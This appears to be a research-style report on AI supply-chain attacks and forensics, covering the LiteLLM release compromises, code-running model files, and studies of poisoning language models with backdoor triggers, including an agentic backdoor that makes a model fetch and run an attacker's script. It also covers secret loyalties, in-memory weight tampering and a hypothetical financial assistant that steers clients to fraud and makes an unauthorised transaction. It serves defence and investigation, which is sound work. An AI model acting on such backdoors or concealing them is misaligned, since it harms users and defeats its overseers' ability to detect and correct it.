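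Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI stopped offering it at 13:23. The infected Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the image registry.

The malware again used a Python startup file, so it ran even on machines where no program loaded LiteLLM, as Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* explains. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, found that the malware could also load further code from a remote server. According to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), the malware took provider keys from the gateway's database, passwords saved in browsers, and tokens for AI coding tools. PyTorchKR told users to delete the malicious files before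 installing a clean version. The usual installer is a Python program, so running it first would have started the malware again.

The package had about 49,000 downloads, according to figures from the security company Wiz that Martin reports. That count is a poor guide to the number of victims, since an automated build may download the same package many times a day. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to, which fits the LLMjacking pattern. PyPI had already withdrawn the package by then, but withdrawal does not protect machines that have run the code. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach.

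| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First way in | Compromised Trivy scanner | Master key exposed in May and never revoked |
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Route to users | Direct upload to PyPI with a stolen credential | LiteLLM's own release system |
| Official Docker images | Clean | Infected |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes, by LiteLLM's account | About 1 hour 44 minutes |
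| Downloads | 46,996 in 46 minutes | About 49,000 |

The October version was harder to recognise as a fake because LiteLLM's own system had built it and given it a valid signature. Comparing the package with LiteLLM's public source code might still have exposed the attack, since the release system had taken the package's files from somewhere else. Few users make that comparison, and LiteLLM has not always made it easy. For version 1.99.0, it built the PyPI package and the Docker image from different revisions of the code.

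LiteLLM has since changed how it signs releases and worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to find further flaws. LiteLLM says AI agents can quickly work out a flaw from its public patch, so it now plans to send fixes for the most severe flaws to a private registry before publishing them. The reasoning is sound, but users of the public version will wait longer for those fixes.

### What the audit logs could and could not show

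GitHub's audit logs record which account did what, and when. An investigator could use them to see that an account had switched off the protections on LiteLLM's release repository, that one account had started the release, and that another had approved it. But because each action came with a valid token, the logs could not show that a single attacker was using all of these accounts.

The attacker probably used several identities to avoid leaving a conspicuous trail, as Jensen and Wang believe. The owner's token alone could do everything, so the engineers' tokens served more to hide the attack than to extend access. A log would look odd if one account proposed, approved and published its own change, but it is normal for one engineer to propose a change and another to approve it.

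Switching off the protections was still conspicuous, and an automatic alert for that change would have been useful, but it might not have been enough. If the attacker made the change shortly before the release, someone at LiteLLM would have had to read the alert and act on it before dawn. The attacker had owner access for eleven days, and LiteLLM did not stop the release.

The records were more useful after the attack. LiteLLM used them to work out the sequence of events within about two days and to see what the attacker had searched for in its other systems. Its first reconstruction was wrong. PyTorchKR reported that, on the day of the release, the team believed the attacker had found the GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM gateway exposed to the internet. LiteLLM corrected this on 23 October. It also listed every token it believed the attacker could have reached, then revoked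 those and all the others. This prudent step suggests that the company did not trust its records to rule anything out.

LiteLLM's users had to rely on their own records. The gateway can keep an audit log, and since version 1.99.0 does so by default, but only for customers with an Enterprise licence. Even this log would probably not show the October theft, because the malware took keys from the database, bypassing the gateway's management functions. Records of outgoing network connections would be better evidence, because the malware had to send the stolen keys out.

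### Model files that run code

Some model file formats can run code when the file is loaded. The best-known example is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions. Loading the file carries out the instructions, so a malicious file can run commands on a computer before anyone uses the model. PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building models, uses pickle for its ordinary saved files.

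Safetensors, a safer format developed by Hugging Face, stores only the weights and a description of how they are arranged, so the file contains no code for the loading program to execute. PyTorch can also open pickle files in a restricted mode that accepts only weights and a short list of simple objects.

These measures protect only the weights file. Some models come with their own Python code, which the loading software runs if the programmer turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* cites research on configuration files that trigger malicious code during loading even though the model file is unchanged. A safe format also doesn't prevent a backdoor in the weights, which needs no malicious code.

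Attackers can tamper with the software that loads a model instead of the model itself. They did this to Ultralytics' widely used image-recognition package, publishing altered versions that installed a cryptocurrency miner. They had changed the code that downloads and opens models, so a user could download a safe model and still run the malware.

### Why a model's name is weak evidence

Programs usually fetch a model by name, but the name does not guarantee which files they will receive. Software has the same problem. In the October attack on LiteLLM, Docker labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected images for about two and a half hours, so anyone who used those labels to download an image during that time got an infected one.

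A program that requests a model from Hugging Face by name normally gets whatever files are in the repository at that moment. The owner can replace those files, and so can anyone who steals the owner's credentials. If an account closes and Hugging Face lets someone else register its name, programs that still use the old name may download the new owner's files. Programmers can avoid these problems by requesting an exact revision, identified by a hash, which Hugging Face recommends but does not require.

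Model names can also mislead people. The part before the slash identifies the account that uploaded the model, and the account's owner chooses the rest. An attacker can therefore give a malicious model a name that resembles a popular one, which is called typosquatting. Honest uploaders also reuse famous names, which makes typosquatting harder to spot. For instance, "lxyuan/distilbert-student" comes from the account lxyuan, not from Hugging Face, which developed the original DistilBERT.

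### How flagged models stay in use

Scanners catch many risky model files, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, published in October 2026, examines what happens to them afterwards. Researchers at Adelaide University started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name, then used Hugging Face's data to find derived models and hosted applications.

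| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Derived models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

More than three quarters of the flagged models appeared in no public code on GitHub. The most referenced one, with 976 mentions, was a tiny model that Hugging Face made for testing, and developers mostly use it in automated tests. Searching public code for exact names misses private code and programs that build a model's name from several pieces, so the flagged models could be used more than these figures show.

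The lxyuan model, which classifies text as positive or negative, shows how widely one file can spread. Users had downloaded it more than 655,000 times, and the researchers found it in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 hosted applications. Other people had trained 24 new models from it, only four of which had moved to Safetensors. Warnings about the original appear only on its page, so a person who downloads a derived model may never see them. Programmers have tools that alert them when a software package they use turns out to be dangerous, but the researchers found no mature equivalent for models.

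Whether an attacker can exploit a flagged model depends partly on how a program loads it, and a flag is not evidence that anyone has done so. The researchers therefore also examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. They found 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the reported flaw. In 272 of them, the loading function offered no protection against malicious pickle files. In another 261, the programmer had omitted the available protection or turned it off. Separately, 48 places allowed the model's own code to run.

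The figure of 261 probably overstates the danger because it includes programs that don't specify whether to use PyTorch's restricted mode. PyTorch has used this mode by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025, so some of these programs are safe with an up-to-date version of PyTorch, though many research projects run on old versions.

The researchers also looked for recurring patterns in how programs handled flagged models. No program in these patterns checked a hash or verified the model's publisher before loading it, though some checked other conditions, such as whether a copy was already on the disk. The method keeps only the most frequent patterns for each software library, so it could miss checks that a few careful projects perform.

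Many libraries fetch and load models through the same few functions, so safer defaults in those functions would protect many projects without requiring thousands of programmers to change their habits.

### What developers report

The same Adelaide team had already studied the problems that developers describe to one another. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, first released in December 2025, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million posts from Hugging Face and related GitHub projects. Only about 1% contained an explicit security term such as "vulnerability". The researchers trained a small language model to recognise security discussions that lacked these terms, which raised the share identified to 14%, or 312,868 posts.

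That total is approximate. The researchers tested the classifier on 100 posts, of which only 18 concerned security, and it scored 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They also counted accidents as security issues, so the total includes more than attacks.

They then read 753 of the posts closely and sorted them into 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution. Incompatible software packages and unsafe loading of model files were among the most frequent problems. Developers often had no concrete solution for problems with models and data, and the fixes they suggested were often indirect. This is unsurprising, since a trained model is much harder to repair than a program.

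These discussions can also provide an early warning. During the Ultralytics attack, users asked on GitHub why the package on PyPI didn't match the source code, and other projects reported unexpected cryptocurrency mining. Formal vulnerability databases can take up to 392 days to publish a problem, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. But while a cryptocurrency miner uses enough computing power for people to notice, malware that quietly copies keys, as the malware in LiteLLM did, gives users much less to report.

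## How can a model be compromised without malicious code?

An attacker can change a model's behavior by changing its weights, without adding any code for a scanner to find. The attacker can plant text in the model's training data, retrain or replace the finished weights, or alter the weights in the memory of the machine that runs them. Different companies control the data, the weights and the machines, so the company that lets the change in often cannot see its effects.

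*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report, distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable or reliable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The simplest subversion is a general political bias, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. Backdoors are harder to find because ordinary questions don't trigger them. The most ambitious form is a secret loyalty, in which the model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations, without a trigger, and adapts its behaviour to avoid discovery. In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models were not yet capable enough for this but might be soon.

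### The 250-document experiment

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from a very large amount of text, much of it copied from the public web. Anyone who can publish a web page or post code can try to get poisoned text into that data without breaking into a company. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that means 260 million poisoned tokens, which few attackers could place.

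Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). The team came mainly from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights). They usually used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount, to separate the effect of model size from that of data. Including repeats, they trained 72 models.

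The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. They measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as noticeable damage, and the successful backdoors produced rises of more than 200.

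Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack had about the same effect on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest. Smaller experiments supported this result. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned a different model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data.

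The experiment has limits. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and a user would notice it at once. The 13-billion-parameter model is small compared with the leading commercial models, and the main experiment stopped after pretraining, whereas a commercial model goes through several more rounds of training. When the team trained the German-switching model on more clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate they could not predict. They also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, while a real attacker has to get them past a developer's filters first.

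*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against concluding that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Banerjee and Aarne are less careful, taking the 250-document result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison models of any size.

### From gibberish to running commands

The most important follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, appeared in October 2026. Hu, Hu and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, tried to plant a backdoor that would do real harm and survive the rest of a model's training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer.

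When the trigger appeared, the backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it on the user's machine. The attacker could change that script at any time without modifying the model again. One trigger was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear during normal work on that company's machines.

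| Model size (parameters) | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In these figures, a prompt counts as a success for the attacker if the agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 tries. If all prompts were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8% per try would produce the 92.7%. The result is still serious because an agent in daily use would encounter a common file path many times.

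The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability. They never issued the malicious command on a set of ordinary test prompts, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of tries when the trigger was removed from the attack prompts. Poison written as ordinary technical prose usually worked better than poison written as sample conversations, which is a problem for developers who filter their data by looking for suspicious formats.

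The backdoor in this study did something dangerous, and clean training did not erase it, which removes two reasons for comfort about the 2025 result. But the study did not show that 250 documents are enough for such an attack. A share of 0.1% was 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the earlier experiment. At the lowest share tested, 0.0005% (about 500,000 tokens), the backdoor in the largest model was much weaker but still present.

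Hu and colleagues also found that larger models kept the backdoor better, but larger models kept less of a different kind of manipulation. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes using planted public comments to make models favour one entity, such as a brand or a person, over another. After clean training as assistants, models with 65 million parameters retained about 40% of the shift, while those with around a billion retained less than 15%. The two results may be compatible, because a general preference shows up in ordinary answers, so ordinary training has a chance to correct it, whereas clean data may never affect a behaviour that needs a trigger.

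The model developer has the best chance of noticing poisoned pretraining data because no one else has the whole dataset. But the developer would have to search billions of documents without knowing the trigger. A vendor that compiles web data could pass on poisoned documents without realising it, and a deployer sees only the finished model's answers.

### Fine-tuning data and finished weights

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. Poisoned examples are harder to place there, but they make up a larger share of the data. Banerjee and Aarne say an attacker would usually need inside access, since most of this data is private, and suspect that developers check it less strictly than web data. Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, and an attacker could infiltrate one of them instead of the developer.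 A data vendor that serves several developers could deliver the same poisoned data to all of them.

An attacker may need to poison very little data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusal examples (2%) made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. A later round of clean training on human preferences disabled the backdoor. A similar round had almost no effect on the command-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, perhaps because the training covered safe conversation rather than commands. Developers can't count on later training to remove a backdoor that the training doesn't address.

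The newest results suggest that clean data can also affect whether poisoning works. *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) reports experiments that fine-tuned models to answer someone named Michael in German. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never produced the behaviour, and 100,000 produced it at most 4% of the time. Yet in one run, 2,500 poisoned examples mixed with 97,500 clean ones produced it 92% of the time. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the behaviour appeared regardless of how much clean data was added, up to 400,000 examples, which fits the earlier finding that only the number of poisoned examples matters. With 500, enough clean data weakened the behaviour.

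A company that buys data might check a suspect batch by training a small model on that batch alone. With this kind of poison, the company could find nothing wrong even though the batch would cause problems once mixed with the rest of the training data.

Attackers can also alter the finished weights rather than the data. Someone can fine-tune a backdoor into a model before uploading it to a hub. An intruder with write access to a developer's or inference host's storage could replace the weights with a separately trained copy, which Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap. They are less worried about direct edits, because setting many weights to zero is easy to see and adding random noise causes a sudden drop in performance compared with the developer's saved versions.

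This is true of crude sabotage, but an attacker who retrains the model carefully may leave neither sign. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models matched clean ones on standard tests, and an attacker could aim for the same result by retraining a finished model.

Comparing hashes, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend, is a better defence against a swap. The developer, the host and any deployer that downloads the original model can all do it. A deployer that rents the model over the internet never receives a file to check, so it relies on the host. Derived models on a hub are even harder to check, because their weights are supposed to differ from the original's and only the uploader knows what the extra training contained.

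### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Poisoned data can look harmless even to someone who reads all of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. The researchers told one model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on those numbers. The numbers contained no reference to cats, but the second model sometimes picked up the obsession and named cats when asked for its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also produced it in open-weight models from Alibaba and Google.

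Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when they started from different ones. This suggests that, with shared starting weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's output can adjust its weights so that it behaves more like the teacher in general. The student can then pick up habits that have nothing to do with the numbers.

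The 2026 paper argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on open-weight models and can't determine what happened in OpenAI's. Even if the explanation is right, buyers still have reason for caution, because LoRA is popular with companies that adapt other people's models on a limited budget.

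Reading samples or filtering for bad words is not enough to protect a company that buys synthetic data (text written by a model). The buyer needs to know which model wrote the data, what base model it came from, and what instructions or extra training it had. A generator from a different model family is safer than one related to the model being trained. The buyer should also test the trained model on subjects that the data never mentions. Even an honest vendor could pass on a trait without knowing that its own model had it. Neither side can judge the risk alone, because the vendor knows about the generator and the buyer knows about the model being trained.

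A model trained on another model's outputs raises the same problem indirectly, because the deployer sees neither the teacher model nor the data. For example, Intercom's customers don't know which open-weight model Fin's Apex is built on, so they can't tell which other models share its starting weights.

Attackers can deliberately compromise a model through its training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe research on the Phantom Transfer attack, in which a model told exactly how the attack worked still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. They also cite work in which a model acquired a backdoor by generalising, although neither the trigger nor the behaviour appeared in its training data.

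### Changing the weights in memory

A company can check a model's file thoroughly and still run an altered model. When a server starts a model, it copies the weights from storage into working memory, including the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the calculations. Anyone who can write to this memory afterwards can change the weights or the model's instructions without changing the file on disk or its hash. Eclypsium, which sells security for hardware and firmware (a device's built-in software), calls this an "integrity gap", according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

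Eclypsium worked with Nvidia to demonstrate the problem on Nvidia equipment and published its findings on 29 October 2026. 何 (2026) describes two demonstrations in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In one, altered weights raised a model's estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, the model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says such a change can take less than a minute and would be invisible to users. Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that a change could also push a coding model towards insecure code.

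According to Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, the attacker must first get into either the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff manage a server remotely, or the data processing unit, which handles data traffic and can reach the server's memory. Certain protections must also be switched off. Two independent hardware experts whom CNN consulted found the results credible. Nvidia replied that the scenarios were already known in the industry and that strong memory protections block this route.

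Both companies can be right, because Eclypsium has shown what happens when the protections are off and Nvidia is describing machines where they are on. Neither account establishes how many AI servers have the protections on, which is what a deployer would most like to know.

Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes two research teams that used errors in the memory of Nvidia graphics cards to take control of the whole host computer. The attacks work only if a feature that restricts devices' access to memory is off, which is the default. In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in management controllers from several large manufacturers and counted about 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. The count covers servers of all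 kinds, and not every exposed controller is necessarily vulnerable.

Hardware attacks can also break a model. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* explains how electrical interference can change a bit of memory that the attacker never accessed. A computer stores each weight as a basic value and an exponent, which sets its scale. In one common 16-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent can make a small weight 65,536 times larger. Osborne's *AI's hidden attack surface* (2026) reports that one such flip cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. An operator would soon notice such a large drop, but the altered medical advice in Eclypsium's demonstration would be much harder to spot.

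A server manufacturer, a firmware supplier, a cloud platform or an intruder at any of them could introduce this kind of change. The cloud platform or inference host is best placed to detect it, because it can inspect the firmware and settings and, with suitable hardware, obtain attestation of what is running. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no connection to the machines that run it. The deployer sees only the model's answers, and a single bad answer looks much like an ordinary mistake.

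### What the few known cases can tell us

All of these attacks work in experiments, but there are very few publicly documented poisonings of models in commercial use. Banerjee and Aarne say that such attacks are already happening and give one example. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. To confirm that the planted text caused this, an investigator would have to find it in R1's training data, which DeepSeek has not published. Even if the account is accurate, one researcher's demonstration is little evidence of how often criminals or governments attempt such attacks.

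There are some grounds for thinking that poisoning is mostly a laboratory problem. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main suspects, because theft and ransomware pay better for less work. The October intrusions fit that view. The intruder at Fireworks took the weights of unfinished models, and Fireworks has not described any tampering. People who poison web data also can't control whether their text gets through the filters, and may never find out whether the poisoning worked.

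The lack of reported cases would be strong evidence against widespread poisoning only if someone would probably have found and reported it. Suppose, for illustration, that each poisoned model has a 1% chance of public exposure. If there were 5 such models, the chance of hearing about none would be 95%. With 50, it would still be about 60%, so hearing about none would be only about 1.6 times as likely with 5 poisoned models as with 50. If the chance of exposure were 50%, hearing about none would almost rule out 50 poisoned models.

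For sabotage, the chance of exposure is probably quite high, since customers complain when a model stops working. For a good backdoor, it may well be close to the 1% in the example, because the attacker has good reason to leave the backdoor unused until it is worth using, and a victim who sees it triggered may mistake it for a bug. The small number of known cases does not show that poisoning is common either, since there would also be few cases if almost nobody had tried it.

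Deliberate tests would be more informative than waiting for real cases. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises, led by the US government, in which security companies try to poison leading models. The organisers would know how many attempts had been made, so they could count how many the developers caught.

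## What can each company in the chain see?

Whether anyone notices a stolen key or a poisoned model depends on what the companies in the chain can see, and most of them see only the systems they run. In a common arrangement, a deployer rents a model from an inference host, which rents its machines from a cloud platform. The table lists the records each party in this arrangement could collect, though many collect less.

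| Party | Access and identity logs | Network and system logs | Prompts and outputs | Agent traces | Billing and usage data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Staff access to its data and weights | Its own training machines | None, unless it runs the model or the host shares them | None, unless it runs the model | Its direct customers |
| Data vendor | Who opened, changed or downloaded a dataset | Its storage and labelling tools | None | None | Sales of datasets |
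| Inference host | Which customer's key made each request | Its model servers | All that pass through its servers | Tool calls the model asks for, and the results it receives | Requests and tokens for each key |
| Cloud platform | Sign-ins to the host's cloud account | Traffic to and from the rented machines | None, unless it is also the host | None, unless it is also the host | Machine time and storage |
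| Deployer | Its own staff and users | Its own systems | Its own | Every step that its own software carries out | Its own bills |
| Outside investigator | Only what companies hand over | Only what companies hand over | Its own test questions, and transcripts from users | Only what companies hand over | Only what companies hand over |

One intrusion can leave evidence with several of these parties. In the Uber breach, Uber controlled the storage logs, while Fireworks knew someone was misusing its credentials.

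No company can trace harm from an altered model back to its cause using only its own records. A data vendor may know who changed a dataset, but only the developer knows which models it trained on that dataset. The host knows which copy of the weights it loaded, and the deployer knows what the assistant then did.

### The same model on different clouds

Who sees a customer's prompts can depend on the contract, even when the product is the same. For example, customers can buy Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

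On Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS runs Claude models from copies of Anthropic's software, kept in accounts that Anthropic cannot enter, according to AWS's *Data protection*. Anthropic therefore sees no prompts, outputs or logs. For the Claude Fable 5 series, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them, according to AWS's *Data retention*, but does not pass them to Anthropic. Google Cloud also keeps them for up to 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but requires customers to let it share them with Anthropic. If a thief used stolen keys to misuse Claude Fable 5 on both clouds, Anthropic could read only the prompts and outputs from Google Cloud.

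Amazon's customers can also buy Claude through a service that Anthropic runs itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic processes the prompts and AWS handles identity and billing. Each response carries one request number for AWS's records and another for Anthropic's, so a deployer that saves both can match the two sets of records. However, CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, covers requests to the model only if the customer turns on that logging and pays for it, so with the default settings a deployer could save AWS's request number and find no matching entry. The request log in Anthropic's console shows times, models and token counts, but not the text.

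Bedrock has different defaults. CloudTrail is active from the day a customer opens an account (AWS, *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*), but the log of full requests and responses is off until the customer enables it (AWS, *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*).

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the model even when it runs on Microsoft's machines. Customers can give their copy of the model any name, so someone reading a log that stores only this name may not be able to tell which model answered.

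### Three levels of access

An investigator's conclusions depend on which records they can get. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, published in August 2026, describes three levels of access. White-box access includes the model's weights, training data and training records. A developer examining its own model usually has this. Grey-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as prompts, logs, tool calls, settings and the documents an assistant can search. A deployer that rents its model typically has this level. Black-box access is limited to the system's inputs and outputs. A regulator often starts with this level and has to ask the companies for anything more.

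The paper applies these levels to an invented case. A financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's model. The assistant can search a document store, read customers' past conversations and carry out transactions that pass automatic policy checks. Over several weeks it begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction.

The paper suggests five possible causes. An attacker may have poisoned the data used to fine-tune the model, corrupted a document in the store, or hidden instructions in text that the assistant read (prompt injection). The provider may have updated the model, or the checks on transactions may have been too weak. The firm can investigate the documents, the hidden instructions and the checks, but it needs the provider's records to investigate the fine-tuning data and the update. An investigator must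 also consider that there may have been no attack and the model gave bad advice on its own.

The firm compares its prompts, documents, tool calls and policy logs. It finds that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the checks ran as configured. The paper gives these findings medium confidence. They narrow the search, but checks that run as configured can still be too weak.

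The provider has the weights and training data. It links the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples, a finding the paper rates as high-confidence. The regulator has only the harmful answers and whatever the firm sends. It can show a pattern of harmful advice by building a substitute model that imitates the assistant, but it cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the text the model received. Its confidence is low. The firm's incident report gives the fullest account, combining the provider's explanation of the cause with the firm's own evidence of how the behaviour reached clients.

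The provider has the best evidence and also the most to lose from it, because it shows that the fault lies in the provider's own training data. If the provider blamed the firm's documents instead, a regulator would have trouble checking that claim. Many real supply chains are more complex than this example. If an outside vendor had supplied the fine-tuning data, the provider might find the poisoned examples without learning who wrote them.

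A deployer that runs its own agent software can have excellent grey-box records. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's machine and can use a model hosted elsewhere. They copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies. One folder contained most of the evidence, including conversations, tool calls, the model's written reasoning and earlier versions of the settings. It also contained keys for the model provider and the user's messaging accounts, so an investigator who copies the folder also copies the keys. The records are ordinary files, so an intruder who controls the agent may be able to rewrite them.

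### Which records disappear first

Investigators try to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. On an ordinary computer, they copy the memory before the disks. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* proposes an equivalent "order of volatility" for AI systems.

| Order | Record | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's working state in GPU memory | Later calculations overwrite it, often within seconds |
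| 2 | The full text given to the model, including instructions and retrieved documents | It usually disappears with the request unless someone logs it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | They disappear unless someone is already capturing them |
| 4 | The working memory of the host's and agent's programs | It disappears when the program or machine restarts |
| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | They last until someone deletes them, if logging was on |
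| 6 | The documents that the assistant can search | They change as people add and remove material |
| 7 | Saved agent traces and memory | They last if the software saves them |
| 8 | Model weights | They last, but only those who hold them can examine them |
| 9 | Training data and records of training | They last longest and usually stay with the developer |

Saving everything at the top of the table would be impractical. While a model answers, it keeps a cache of earlier calculations so it doesn't have to repeat them for every new token. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) puts this cache at more than 40 gigabytes for one 128,000-token request to a 70-billion-parameter model. Hosts' software discards cached data when the memory fills up.

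The full text given to the model is much smaller and more useful. It would show an investigator the corrupted document or hidden instruction that the model received. The customer's question alone is a poor substitute, because the assistant's software adds its own instructions and search results before passing it to the model.

Deleting a corrupted document or restarting a server can destroy evidence. A firm should save a copy of the whole store before deleting the document. Weights are near the bottom of the table because the stored file is durable, but in Eclypsium's demonstration the attacker changed only the copy in memory. A restart would reload the correct weights and erase the only direct evidence of the attack.

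The most durable evidence is often unavailable to the company that needs it. A deployer can capture its prompts and tool calls if it turns on logging before an incident, but the training data that might explain them usually belongs to someone else. The paper calls this a "volatility reachability inversion".

The order is only a guide, since software settings can matter more than the type of record. For example, OpenClaw saves full transcripts in the user's home folder but writes its running logs to a temporary folder, which many Linux machines empty when they restart.

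### Why a past event is hard to reproduce

An engineer can often reproduce an ordinary program's failure by running it again with the same input, but this is less reliable with a language model. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks among them partly at random, so one prompt can produce many different answers. In an agent, the differences accumulate because an early choice of tool affects what the model reads afterwards. Gruber and Hilgert warn that identical inputs can leave different traces.

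If the financial assistant recommended the fraudulent product in 5% of relevant conversations, an investigator who replayed 20 such conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The investigator would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

This calculation assumes that the model hasn't changed. A provider can update or withdraw a model without telling its customers, and in the paper's example the regulator discovers that the provider has already done so. If the new model behaves well, replaying old prompts cannot show whether the update removed the fault or the fault was in the documents all along. The documents, tools and settings may also have changed since the incident.

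A model retired from one service is sometimes still available on another. Google sets its own retirement dates for the Claude models it runs, and these can differ from Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. An investigator could test the copy that is still available, but would need proof that both services had run the same version with the same settings.

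### Ordinary records around the model

Some of the best evidence in an AI investigation has little to do with AI. In their November paper *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) list the records that companies create at seven stages of an AI system's life, including data acquisition, training, deployment and everyday use. They deliberately left the stages unordered, because an investigator who places a crime at one stage might otherwise ignore evidence from another.

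The list is most helpful for companies that cannot see the finished product. A data vendor sees none of an assistant's conversations, but may have access logs for the dataset, correspondence about the sale, payment records and the accounts of the people who labelled the data. In the financial case, these could help identify who supplied the poisoned examples. If investigators suspect that someone swapped a model during deployment, they can compare the copy one company sent with the copy the other received. If they cannot access the model, usage and billing records may be their only evidence.

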